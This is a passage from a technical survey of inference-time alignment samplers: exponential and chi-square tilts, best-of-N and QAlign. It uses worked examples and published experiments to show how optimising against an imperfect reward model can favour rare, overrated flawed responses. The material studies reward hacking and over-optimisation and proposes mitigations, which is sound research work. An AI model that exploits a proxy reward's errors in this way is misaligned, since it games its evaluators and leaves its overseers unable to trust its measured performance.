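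The harder condition is that the error bound must hold on every response. A learned reward model might well be accurate to 0.01 on typical text, but nobody can check it on every response a language model could write. Adding a constant to the reward leaves the tilt unchanged, so errors that are the same everywhere don't count, and ε can be half the gap between the largest and smallest errors.

### An exact sampler that gets worse

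The following example has three responses. The proxy scores the good one and the mediocre one correctly but gives its highest score to a flawed one that the reference model rarely writes.

| Response | π_ref | r̂ | r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Mediocre | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | 0.01 | 2 | 0 |

At β = 0.2, the weights are 0.50 · e⁵ = 74.2, 0.49 and 0.01 · e¹⁰ = 220.3. They add up to 295.0, so an exact sampler returns the good response 25.2% of the time and the flawed one 74.7% of the time. Because only the good response has any intended reward, the average intended reward is 0.252. The same calculation for other settings gives:

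| β | Good | Mediocre | Flawed | Average r̂ | Average r* | Average r* under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.255 | 0.038 | 0.784 | 0.707 | 0.731 |
| 0.5 | 0.781 | 0.104 | 0.115 | 1.012 | 0.781 | 0.881 |
| 0.2 | 0.252 | 0.002 | 0.747 | 1.745 | 0.252 | 0.993 |

The sampling error is zero in every row. The misspecification term, which is the difference between the last two columns, grows from 0.024 at β = 1 to 0.742 at β = 0.2.

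With u = exp(1/β), the average intended reward is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.49/u + 0.01u). It peaks at u = 7 (β = 0.51) and falls back to the reference model's 0.5 at u = 49 (β = 0.26). When β is below 0.51, strengthening the tilt raises the proxy reward but lowers the intended one, which is over-optimisation. When β is below 0.26, the user would do better without steering.

Suppose a faulty sampler at β = 0.2 returns an exact draw from the target half the time and a draw from the reference model the other half. Its total variation distance from the target is 0.37, which is very poor. But its average intended reward is (0.252 + 0.500)/2 = 0.376, compared with 0.252 for the exact sampler. The sampling term is negative here because the error moves the output towards the reference model, which has a higher intended reward than the target. At β = 0.5, the same fault lowers the intended reward from 0.781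 to 0.641. Without knowing r*, we can't tell whether fixing a sampler will raise the intended reward.

The tanh bound holds in this example but is loose at larger β. The proxy's errors are 0, 0 and 2, so ε is 1 after subtracting a constant. The bound is 0.46 at β = 1, 0.76 at β = 0.5 and 0.99 at β = 0.2, while the actual distances between the two tilted distributions are 0.03, 0.11 and 0.75.

Making the flawed response rarer offers limited protection, because the β below which it overtakes the good response depends on the logarithm of its reference probability. That threshold is 0.256 at a probability of 1%, and it falls only to 0.076 when the flawed response is ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million. Rarity does offer some practical protection, since a method that draws whole responses would need around a million draws to find the flaw at that probability. Guided samplers such as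 VGB are designed to avoid needing so many draws. If the guide points towards the flawed response, a better sampler would find it sooner.

### Average error and coverage

Reward models are normally trained and tested on their average error over some set of responses, so a useful theorem should start from that error. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) assumes that the proxy reward and the true reward r* both lie between 0 and R, and measures the proxy by its mean squared error (MSE) on responses drawn from the reference model. The algorithm can draw responses and look up their proxy scores and their probabilities under the reference model, but it has no access to r*.

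Their upper bounds rest on an inequality that connects average error on the reference model's responses to error on the responses the steered model produces. For a distribution q, let C(q) be the average of q(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from q. This is a measure of coverage, and it is smaller when the reference model already produces what q produces. (The coverage coefficient in Rohatgi and colleagues' theorems is the maximum of the same ratio, which can be much larger.) By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

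|E_q[r̂] − E_q[r\*]| ≤ √(C(q) · MSE).

In the three-response example, the MSE is 0.01 · 2² = 0.04. At β = 1, C(π̂) is 1.28 and the inequality limits the gap between the two average rewards to 0.23, while the actual gap is 0.08. At β = 0.2, C(π̂) is 55.9, the limit is 1.50, and the actual gap is 1.49. The MSE is the same in both cases, but the stronger tilt multiplies its effect.

Huang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every algorithm in their setting, with any amount of computation. For any coverage value C from 16 up to the largest that the reference model allows, there are an intended reward, a proxy with the given MSE and a comparison policy with coverage at most C such that the algorithm falls short of that policy by at least

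¼ · √(C · MSE).

With C = 100 and an MSE of 0.01, this is 0.25. A simple case shows where the formula comes from. If the proxy is wrong by d on a set of responses with reference probability 1/C and right elsewhere, the MSE is d²/C, so d can be as large as √(C · MSE). A policy that produces only those responses has coverage C. If the proxy underrates those responses by d, the algorithm cannot detect it.

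The lower bound is a worst-case result. No algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss based on MSE and coverage alone, but the loss may be much smaller for a particular reward model.

### Best-of-N declines as N grows

Best-of-N has no β, and the number of draws N sets how strongly the proxy steers the output. Up to a constant factor, and for N large enough relative to C, Huang and colleagues bound its shortfall against a policy with coverage C by

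R · C · log(R/√MSE) / N + √(N · MSE).

The first term falls with N because more draws make it more likely that at least one response is as good as the comparison policy's. The second term rises with N. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as under the reference model, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives √(N · MSE).

With the best choice of N, best-of-N's shortfall scales with the cube root of the MSE, whereas the lower bound for all algorithms scales with its square root. If a better reward model cuts the root-mean-square error by a factor of 1,000, the lower bound falls by the same factor, but the bound for well-tuned best-of-N falls only by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the shortfall does shrink this slowly. However, if the maximum ratio between the comparison policy and the reference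 model is small as well as the average, best-of-N with the right N comes close to the square-root rate.

They also show that the loss described by the rising term can occur. For any N above a constant, there is a case with good coverage in which best-of-N loses at least √(N · MSE), up to constant and logarithmic factors. The loss can therefore be large when N is large, even if the average error is very small. For example, if the root-mean-square error is 0.01, √(N · MSE) reaches 1 at N = 10,000.

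In the three-response example, best-of-N returns the flawed response whenever it appears among the N draws, and otherwise the good one if that appears. The average intended reward is 0.99^N − 0.49^N:

| N | 1 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average r* | 0.500 | 0.740 | 0.928 | 0.851 | 0.526 | 0.076 |

The best choice is N = 6, and from N = 69 onwards best-of-N does worse than a single draw. Finding either number requires r*. Huang and colleagues point out that a practitioner may have no way of knowing where the decline begins, especially since it can differ between prompts.

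### A more cautious tilt

The same paper proposes a sampler with a different target. It replaces the KL penalty with a chi-square penalty,

χ²(q ‖ π_ref) = ½ · E_ref[(q/π_ref − 1)²],

where E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. The distribution that maximises average proxy reward minus β times this penalty is

π_χ(y) = π_ref(y) · max{(r̂(y) − λ)/β, 0},

with the threshold λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Responses scoring below λ disappear, and above it the weight rises in proportion to the score instead of exponentially.

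The KL and chi-square penalties are about equal for small changes from the reference model, but the chi-square penalty is much larger for big ones. In the example, the tilted distribution at β = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.13 from the reference model and a chi-square penalty of 0.14. At β = 0.2, the tilted distribution mostly returns the flawed response, and the values are 3.0 and 27. Because the chi-square penalty equals (C(q) − 1)/2, it limits the quantity that multiplies the reward's error in the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

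The algorithm, called InferenceTimePessimism, has two stages. It draws N responses and solves for the λ that makes their weights average to one. It then uses those weights for rejection sampling on a second batch. "Pessimism" is a principle from reinforcement learning: where the data leave room for doubt about a response's value, assume a low one. With enough draws, the shortfall is at most a constant times

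√(C · MSE) + β · C + MSE/β,

and setting β = √(MSE/C) reduces this to √(C · MSE), which matches the lower bound up to a constant. N does not appear in the formula, so for a fixed β the guarantee survives any increase in the number of draws. Actual performance can still decline with N if it starts out better than the guarantee, but it can't fall below it.

In the example at β = 0.2, the threshold λ must satisfy 0.50(1 − λ) + 0.01(2 − λ) = 0.2, so λ = 0.627. The sampler then returns the good response 93.1% of the time and the flawed one 6.9% of the time, for an intended reward of 0.931. This can't be compared directly with the exponential tilt's 0.252 at the same β, because β multiplies a different penalty in each case. A fairer comparison uses the best β for each tilt. The chi-square tilt reaches 0.962 at β = 0.52, and the exponential tilt reaches 0.781 at β = 0.51.

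The chi-square tilt is also unsafe at some settings. At β = 0.01, λ is exactly 1, the good response has zero weight, and the sampler always returns the flawed one. The theorem's recommended setting avoids this. It is β = 0.14, which gives 0.911, when the MSE is 0.04, the comparison policy is "always good" (C = 2), and constants are ignored. But calculating this setting requires the MSE, which depends on r*.

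Huang and colleagues note that the exponential tilt can fail to reach the √(C · MSE) rate whatever the choice of β. They cite *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on training a model from a fixed set of human comparisons. A sampler proven to sample perfectly from the exponential tilt may therefore be sampling from the wrong family of distributions, even with the best β.

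According to the earlier paper, over-optimisation happens partly because algorithms use the data badly, rather than entirely because the data contain too little information. Standard methods need data that cover every policy they might end up with. With a chi-square penalty, the data need to cover only the policy one wants to match, and the result is never much worse than the reference model. The method is a one-line change to Direct Preference Optimization, a common way of training on comparisons without a separate reward model.

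That guarantee assumes the Bradley-Terry model. For more general preferences, which can include cycles, Huang, Zhan and colleagues prove that coverage of the desired policy alone is not enough for any algorithm. They give a weaker guarantee for a self-play version, under a stronger coverage condition.

### Counting wins instead of points

Squared error is an odd way to judge best-of-N, because multiplying all the proxy scores by ten changes the squared error but not which response is chosen. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, make this objection to the earlier analysis, which Block co-wrote. They also doubt that a numerical r* means much when people supply only comparisons.

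They instead measure the proxy's error as the share of pairs of reference responses that it ranks differently from r*, counting a pair as half when only one of the two rewards ties. They also replace the objective with the win rate, the probability that r* ranks the output above a fresh draw from the reference model, again counting ties as half. In the three-response example, the pairwise error is 0.01 for good-flawed pairs plus 0.0049 for mediocre-flawed pairs, or about 1.5%. The error would be the same if the proxy gave the flawed response a score of 2,000.

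Under these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Its shortfall in win rate is at most a constant times

N · e · log(1/e) + (what N draws cannot reach),

where e is the pairwise error. The second term is roughly the part of the comparison policy's probability that exceeds N times the reference model's, with N reduced by a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block prove a nearly matching lower bound for all algorithms. So the earlier verdict that best-of-N is suboptimal depended on measuring reward in points.

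The decline with N remains because the first term still grows. They remove it with a simple variant that draws N responses, keeps the top 1/M by proxy score, and returns one of those at random. M controls the strength of the steering, and increasing N only makes the cut-off more precise. In the example, M = 2 keeps the top half of the reference distribution, which consists of all the flawed responses (1% of the distribution) and most of the good ones (49%). The intended reward is 0.98 at M = 2 and 0.90 at M = 10. At M = 100, only flawed responses remain.

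| Rule | Best setting in the example | Average r* | A much stronger setting | Average r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt | β = 0.51 | 0.781 | β = 0.2 | 0.252 |
| Best-of-N | N = 6 | 0.928 | N = 256 | 0.076 |
| Chi-square tilt | β = 0.52 | 0.962 | β = 0.01 | 0 |
| Top 1/M | M = 2 | 0.980 | M = 100 | 0 |

The ranking of the rules is specific to this example, although Sriraman and Block prove that the chi-square tilt can be worse than theirs on win rate by an arbitrarily large factor. Each rule has a setting at which the rare flaw dominates.

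Win rate seems a reasonable objective for chat or creative writing, where people want a slightly better answer. But safety also depends on how bad the bad answers are, which win rate does not measure. A model that gives a disastrous answer to one prompt in a hundred loses at most one percentage point of win rate, the same as a model that gives a slightly dull answer equally often. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a small loss in average intended reward.

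### Extreme scores

The results so far assume a bounded reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) drops that assumption and writes the proxy reward as the intended reward plus an error. Its results depend on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of exceeding t eventually shrinks at least exponentially in t, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

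If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any reward target and any positive limit on KL divergence from the reference model, some policy has an average proxy reward above the target and stays within the limit. One can construct such a policy by raising the total probability of responses that score above a large threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average proxy reward. The resulting KL divergence is approximately (c/t) · log((c/t)/p), where p is the total probability of those responses under the reference model.

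Suppose a policy raises the mean proxy reward by about c = 10 by giving probability c/t to outputs with reward near t, which the reference model produces with probability p. If p falls off as 1/t², a heavy tail, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.08 at t = 1,000 and 0.00015 at t = 1,000,000. If p falls off as exp(−t), a light tail, the divergence is about 10 at both values of t. A KL penalty therefore limits the exploitation of light-tailed errors but hardly affects the exploitation of heavy-tailed ones. When the intended reward is light-tailed and the error is heavy-tailed, such policies gain unlimited proxy reward while their intended reward is no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable when people optimise for it.

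If r̂ is heavy-tailed, the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β, so the tilted distribution the sampler is meant to target does not exist. Limiting response length keeps Z finite, but a few extreme scores can still account for nearly all of it.

Kwa and colleagues also have a positive result. If the error and the intended reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the intended reward has no upper limit, then the average intended reward under the exponential tilt grows without limit as β falls to zero, that is, as steering on the imperfect proxy gets stronger.

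Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, using 30,000 sequences of random tokens and 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. A direct search for high-scoring token sequences found none that would raise the average reward much at low KL. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise it by a few hundredths, at a KL divergence of 13.35. These results are mildly reassuring about those two models, but they describe the tail of the proxy reward and are only indirect evidence about the error. The assumption that the error is independent of the intended reward is less plausible. Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice, and it fails in the three-response example, where the error occurs only when the intended reward is zero.

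Hsu and colleagues also distinguish heavy from light tails, but they define the terms differently from Kwa and colleagues, under whose definition no bounded reward can be heavy-tailed. Hsu and colleagues scale the proxy reward to lie between 0 and 1 and ask how many responses score close to the maximum. The share within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), where κ is their tail index. For example, the share within 0.1 of the maximum is 63% for κ = 5, which they call heavy, and 0.001% for κ = 0.2, which they call light.

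The analysis behind Best-of-Tails compares upper bounds on the regret of exponential and linear weighting. When many responses score near the top, the bound is lower for linear weighting, because strong exponential weighting adds distortion for little gain. Exponential weighting has the lower bound when top scores are rare, because it is better at picking them out. Best-of-Tails therefore estimates the tail parameter κ for each prompt from the highest scores in the batch and uses it to adjust between the two kinds of weighting.

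This adapts to the proxy scores, which the algorithm can see, but those scores don't show whether a rare top score belongs to an excellent answer or an overrated one. In the three-response example, the top score is rare and wrong, so exponential weighting is the worse choice. Linear weighting in their sense also differs from the chi-square tilt, because it has no threshold below which responses get zero probability. Even at its strongest, it weights responses in proportion to r̂, so the intended reward in the example is 0.962 and never falls to zero. This makes it more robust than the chi-square tilt with a small β, but it can't concentrate on the best responses when the proxy is right.

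### Errors that do no harm

A large error in the reward doesn't always mean a large loss. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study training by policy gradient, in which the model repeatedly generates responses and raises the probability of those that score above its current average. They sort reward errors by their effect on the intended reward:

- An error on a response that scores below the model's initial average is usually harmless, because training won't raise that response's probability anyway. The exception is when the response was the best one.
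- An error on a response that the initial model almost never produces makes little difference.
- Too low a score for a mediocre response can help. If the mediocre response starts out much likelier than the best one, training with the correct reward first concentrates on it and may take arbitrarily long to move on.
- Too high a score for a bad response can hurt even when it stays below the best response's score, because training can stall there in the same way.

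The proofs cover a simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. In one simulation, the best response has an intended reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8, and the others have −1. Giving the mediocre response a proxy score of −1 lets training go straight to the best response.

A fixed tilt involves no training that could stall, but a similar reward error can still help it, depending on how strong the tilt is. Suppose the reference model gives the best response probability 0.1, the mediocre one 0.6 and a bad one 0.3, with the same three intended rewards. At β = 0.5, tilting by the correct reward gives an average intended reward of 0.82, and tilting by the proxy that scores the mediocre response −1 gives 0.89. At β = 5, the same error lowers the average from 0.41 to 0.31, because the weaker tilt moves much of the mediocre response's probability to the bad one.

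Errors on rare responses are also harmless only within limits. Shang and colleagues' theorem holds for a given length of training, and the responses must be exponentially rarer as training gets longer. Lowering β has a similar effect in the exponential tilt, which is how a response with a probability of 1% could come to dominate in the earlier example.

These results make it hard to rate a reward model without knowing how someone will use it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models and checked whether a reward model's ranking accuracy predicted how much the language models improved. They measured improvement with another reward model, which stood in for the intended reward. Versions of ranking accuracy that ignore probably harmless errors usually predicted improvement better than the standard version, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes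 negative.

### What the bounds need

Applying any of these bounds requires knowing the proxy's error, measured against r*. The tanh bound uses the largest error on any response, Huang and colleagues' theorems use the mean squared error, and Sriraman and Block's use the share of pairs ranked wrongly.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses another such number, the correlation ρ between the proxy and intended rewards on the reference model's behaviour. It proves that optimising the proxy with a chi-square penalty can guarantee an improvement in the unknown intended reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as σ · √(1 − ρ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, so a weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty for moving away from the reference model.

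For single responses, the argument is short. Measure each reward's gain over the reference model in units of its standard deviation there. The part of the proxy that does not vary with the intended reward has variance 1 − ρ², and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much a new distribution can gain from it. This gives

gain in r\* ≥ [gain in r̂ − √((1 − ρ²) · (C(q) − 1))] / ρ.

In the three-response example, ρ is 0.92, which most people would consider excellent for a reward model. The bound guarantees that the exact tilt at β = 1 raises the intended reward by at least 0.17 points, and the actual rise is 0.21. At β = 0.2, the bound allows a fall of up to 0.25 points, and the actual fall is very close to that. So someone with the right ρ could have used the bound to see that the stronger setting risked lowering the intended reward.

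Estimating ρ accurately requires people to grade a sample of responses, with their grades standing in for r*. A designer who could compute r* with a program would normally use it as the reward. As with the judge in Dandapanthula and colleagues' analysis, a sample from the reference model can easily miss a rare flaw. In the three-response example, a sample of 100 graded responses would miss the flaw 37% of the time, and the estimated ρ would then be 1.

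A larger sample narrows the uncertainty slowly. If 1,000 graded responses contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. With rewards between 0 and 1, the MSE could then be as high as 0.003. For a steered model with C(q) = 56, about the value for the example's tilt at β = 0.2, the average proxy reward could then overstate the average intended reward by up to 0.41.

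## Experiments that compare proxy and intended reward

To test whether steering by r̂ improves r*, an experimenter needs a measurable stand-in for r*, usually a larger reward model, an answer key, or a judge who reads the outputs. A method may do better on the stand-in because the sampler comes closer to its target, because the target gives the proxy less influence (a weaker tilt), or because r̂ itself is better. A sampler guarantee covers only closeness to the target, and most experiments change more than one of these factors at once.

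### A larger reward model as the standard

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the best-known design in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). One reward model, called the gold model, stands in for human judges and labels pairs of responses. The experimenters train smaller proxy models on those labels, then optimize a language model against a proxy while tracking both scores. As optimization increases, the proxy score keeps rising, while the gold score rises and then falls. Later experiments found the same decline when answer keys replaced the gold model, but they also found proxies that produced no decline.

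A gold model can grade millions of responses and gives the same response the same score every time. But it is a trained network with its own errors, and the proxy learns from its labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, the proxy will too, and longer answers will look like an improvement in the experiment. The design therefore measures the difference between the proxy and the gold model, but not any further difference between the gold model and people.

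Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) followed this design with small models in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. They used a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia as the reference model, AlpacaRM (trained on human preferences) as the gold model, and proxies with 44 million parameters. They trained the proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 labelled pairs, with either no label noise or 25%, using four random seeds for each combination. Each proxy then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

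In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell as best-of-N used more draws. In others, the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, and not steering at all worked best.

Their remedy, HedgeTune, looks for the selection strength at which the average gold reward peaks. It needs a set of responses with both proxy and gold scores, and it replaces each proxy score with its percentile. It then calculates whether slightly stronger selection would raise or lower the average gold reward at a given strength, and searches for the strength at which it would do neither.

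For the exponential tilt, this condition has a simple form because the derivative of the average r* with respect to 1/β equals the covariance of r* and r̂ under the tilted distribution. Strengthening the tilt raises the average r* as long as higher proxy scores go with higher intended reward among the responses the sampler now returns. In the earlier example with a good, a mediocre and a flawed response, the covariance is 0.15 at β = 1, zero at β = 0.51 and −0.19 at β = 0.2, so the rule gives the correct peak, at β = 0.51.

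The search relies on there being only one turning point. Khalaf and colleagues state that this holds for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. If the example also includes a fourth response with r̂ = 3, r* = 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, the average intended reward is 0.78 at β = 0.5, falls to 0.12 at β = 0.15 and climbs back to 0.96 at β = 0.08. A single peak is guaranteed if r* rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. That pattern seems a reasonable guess for many proxies.

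Calibration data are also scarce at the high proxy scores that best-of-n sampling favors. Best-of-256 returns a response from the top 1% of proxy scores 92% of the time, but a set of 200 graded responses contains only about two from that top 1%.

Most results from the gold-model runs are curves, but Khalaf and colleagues give a clearer number for a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the true reward equal to the proxy except among the top 5% of proxy scores, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true reward. At 50 draws, ordinary best-of-N picks a response from that top 5% about 92% of the time. From about 50 draws onwards, a softened version of best-of-N with the right temperature had a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N. Both methods used the same proxy, so the gain came from weaker selection and from using the true scores to choose its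 strength.

The same paper contains a more direct test of faithful sampling, using Best-of-Poisson, which is best-of-N with N equal to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. If the proxy scores are percentiles, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 higher than that of the exponential tilt with the same average proxy reward. By the derivation of the tilt, this excess is also its KL divergence to the tilted distribution, so the two distributions are within 0.06 of each other in total variation at every strength. In the synthetic test, the true reward of Best-of-Poisson rose and then collapsed, as it did for best-of-N, so a sampler can stay close to the exponential tilt at every strength and still over-optimise.

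Khalaf and colleagues report in their NeurIPS 2025 slides that hedging also helps on two question-answering benchmarks, MMLU Pro and GPQA, with 8-billion-parameter proxies.

### Best-of-N against an answer key

With an answer key, r* is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Grading takes little effort, and the key doesn't share the proxy's errors, but a correct answer reached by bad reasoning still gets a 1. In practice, anyone who had the key would steer the sampler with it directly, but the experimenters withhold it from the sampler to see what a flawed proxy does.

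Huang and colleagues used this design to compare best-of-N with their pessimistic sampler, which replaces the exponential tilt with the chi-square one. The main benchmark was GSM8K, with about a thousand grade-school word problems. They also used 512 harder problems from MATH and about 200 college mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU. For each question they generated about 20,000 responses, then repeatedly drew subsets of up to N = 8,192. The proxies were four open reward models with 1.4 to 8 billion parameters.

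The results on GSM8K at N = 8,192 depend heavily on the proxy. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single draw from the reference model, for the smallest proxy (OASST) and the largest (ARMO-RM).

| Reference model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimistic | ARMO-RM, best-of-N | ARMO-RM, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 ± 2.0 | +4.2 ± 1.8 | +63.7 ± 1.8 | +53.2 ± 1.8 |
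| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 ± 1.9 | +5.2 ± 1.3 | +30.5 ± 1.4 | +29.7 ± 1.2 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 ± 1.2 | +0.3 ± 0.9 | +5.9 ± 0.9 | +4.8 ± 0.8 |

With OASST as the proxy reward, best-of-8,192 was less accurate than sampling without steering. Accuracy rose with N at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. On MATH, Mistral-7B's accuracy loss was 20% (±8). The pessimistic sampler avoided the accuracy loss on GSM8K, where its accuracy generally rose with N and then levelled off. With ARMO-RM as the proxy reward, best-of-N did better than the pessimistic sampler, by about ten points for Mistral-7B.

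Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K problem in detail. ARMO-RM's highest score for any wrong answer was below its highest score for a right one, so best-of-N always picks a right answer to that problem if it draws enough samples. A sampler that discounts high scores is too conservative on that problem.

The comparison favours the pessimistic sampler because it used its best β while best-of-N was fixed at N = 8,192. When best-of-N also uses its best N, the two perform about equally well. Huang and colleagues think this is because the key gives only 0 or 1, and their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is nearly optimal in that case. The pessimistic sampler over-optimised less than best-of-N across a range of β, but it usually needed some tuning to avoid the decline completely.

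The gain with OASST came from giving high proxy scores less influence. Closer sampling cannot explain it, since best-of-N was not designed to approximate the chi-square target. For Mistral-7B, the cautious rule improved the result by 16 points with the proxy held fixed, while switching from OASST to a better reward, ARMO-RM, improved plain best-of-N by 76 points.

### A Markov chain with a fixed target

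None of this tests whether better sampling from the *same* target helps. Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, come closer to doing so. Their method, QAlign, starts with one response from the reference model and repeats three steps:

1. Pick a random position in the current response.
2. Let the reference model rewrite everything from that position on.
3. Move to the new response with probability min{1, exp((r̂(new) − r̂(old))/β) · length(old)/length(new)}, and otherwise keep the old one.

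If β = 0.5 and the new response has the same length but scores half a point lower, the chain moves to it 37% of the time. The length ratio corrects for the choice of position, since a longer response offers more places to cut. In the long run, the chain visits each response at a rate exactly equal to its probability under the exponential tilt. Running the chain doesn't require access to the model's weights or token probabilities.

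More computation therefore brings QAlign closer to a fixed target but strengthens the tilt of best-of-N. Faria and Smith derive an approximate formula for the strength of that tilt. If proxy scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formula implies that best-of-16 resembles a tilt with β = 0.62σ and best-of-1,024 resembles one with β = 0.32σ.

QAlign returns the most common final answer among the chain's responses, rather than a single draw. For open-ended tasks, it returns the response that shares the most wording with the others. The main comparison used Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, with 1,024 samples per question and the reward model from the same family. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

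| Benchmark | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Reward-weighted vote | QAlign | Majority vote, DPO-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 53.0 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
| GSM8K | 74.3 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 87.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 45.3 | 43.7 | 46.1 | 51.5 | 45.4 |
| MMLU-Redux | 57.1 | 59.4 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| IFEval | 59.3 | 72.6 | 49.5 | 75.4 | 76.2 |
| Average | 53.5 | 62.3 | 59.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

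On the intended measure, QAlign's errors kept falling as its computation budget grew, while best-of-N's errors fell at first and then rose. QAlign beats every other method applied to the same model on all five benchmarks. The last column shows a version of the model retrained on 271,000 preference pairs, which does slightly better than QAlign on three of the five. QAlign still has a higher average than the retrained model, mostly because of its score on TruthfulQA, a set of misleading questions.

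Much of QAlign's gain over a single response comes from voting. Faria and Smith report that its average accuracy is 57% higher than that of a single response, which implies that a single response averages about 43%. A plain majority vote, which doesn't use the reward, reaches 62.3%, so voting alone accounts for about 20 points of QAlign's 24-point gain.

The reward-weighted vote is the most useful baseline for judging the sampling itself. It draws independent responses from the reference model and weights each vote by exp(r̂/β). With the same β and unlimited samples, it and QAlign would give the same answer. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows detailed instructions, they are 26 points apart at 1,024 samples, so at least one of them must be far from that limit. Probably a few high-scoring responses dominate the weighted vote, while QAlign's chain explores the target distribution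 better. But the chain could also do well because it has not converged and is still near the reference model. Measuring each method's distance from the target would help decide between these explanations.

In a second experiment, Faria and Smith trained a reward model specifically for GSM8K and generated 4,096 solutions per problem with Llama 3.1 8B. Best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while before its errors began to increase. They then tested on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in the problems and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model became less reliable there, and QAlign, with enough computation, only matched majority vote, which ignores the reward. Sampling more closely from the reward-tilted distribution therefore did no harm on this test, but it gave no advantage over majority vote.

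### Two hundred trusted examples

If an imperfect reward needs less influence in some places than in others, someone has to decide how much. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* uses a small calibration set with known answers for this. Its target is proportional to

π_ref(y)^α · exp(w · r̂(y)),

where w is 1/β in the notation used so far. The exponent α "tempers" the reference model: a value above 1 favours the responses it already finds likely, and 0 removes its influence. Calibration starts from α = w = 1 and adjusts both by gradient ascent to maximise average accuracy on the trusted examples. Either weight can become negative.

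In the first experiment, the reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, answers multiple-choice science questions with pictures from ScienceQA, using a single letter. There are at most five possible responses, so a program can compute the target exactly, without sampling error. The experimenters built synthetic proxies that reward the correct option at a chosen rate, calibrated on 200 questions and tested on 4,041 others.

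Sampling from the reference model gave 63.4% accuracy, and always choosing its most likely letter gave 66.1%. The calibrated mixture generally did better than the reference model or the proxy alone. The proxy's weight, w, fell as the proxy got worse, and the best non-negative weight was zero when the proxy's accuracy was about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing. Below that level, calibration without the non-negativity constraint made w negative, because a proxy that is reliably wrong helps to rule options out.

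Every sampler here is exact, so the choice of target accounts for the whole difference. However, the synthetic errors are milder than those of a learned reward model, because each question has only a handful of answers and a search cannot find a rare response with an extreme score.

The second experiment pools four small language models on GSM8K. One model writes up to 200 candidate solutions, and all four models score every candidate by its average log-probability per token. The experiment uses 200 problems to calibrate the four weights and the remaining 1,119 for testing. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over 20 to 200 candidates.

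| Model writing the candidates | Single draw | Strongest best-of-N baseline | Sampling from the calibrated pool | Taking the pool's top candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Taking the top candidate beats sampling for all four models. Once calibration has improved the score, the randomness of a faithful sample lowers accuracy by 0.4 to 2.6 points in these experiments. Sampling from the pool is at most about one point better than the strongest best-of-N baseline, and slightly worse when Phi-3.5-mini generates the candidates.

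Most of the improvement over a single draw seems to come from better scoring. When Gemma-3-1B generates the candidates, calibration gives Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four models, a weight of 33.9 and Gemma a weight of −0.04. But the size of the weights also determines how concentrated sampling is on the top candidates in the pool. Calibration therefore changes both the reward and the strength of the tilt, and comparing sampling with best-of-N can't separate their effects.

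### Judges

Many requests have no answer key. A human judge is closer to r* than a gold model is, but people disagree, work slowly, and would be too expensive to hire for ten million responses. Experimenters therefore often use a strong language model as the judge. It can grade open-ended writing, but it may share some of the proxy's biases, such as favoring long or confident answers, and so miss the same faults.

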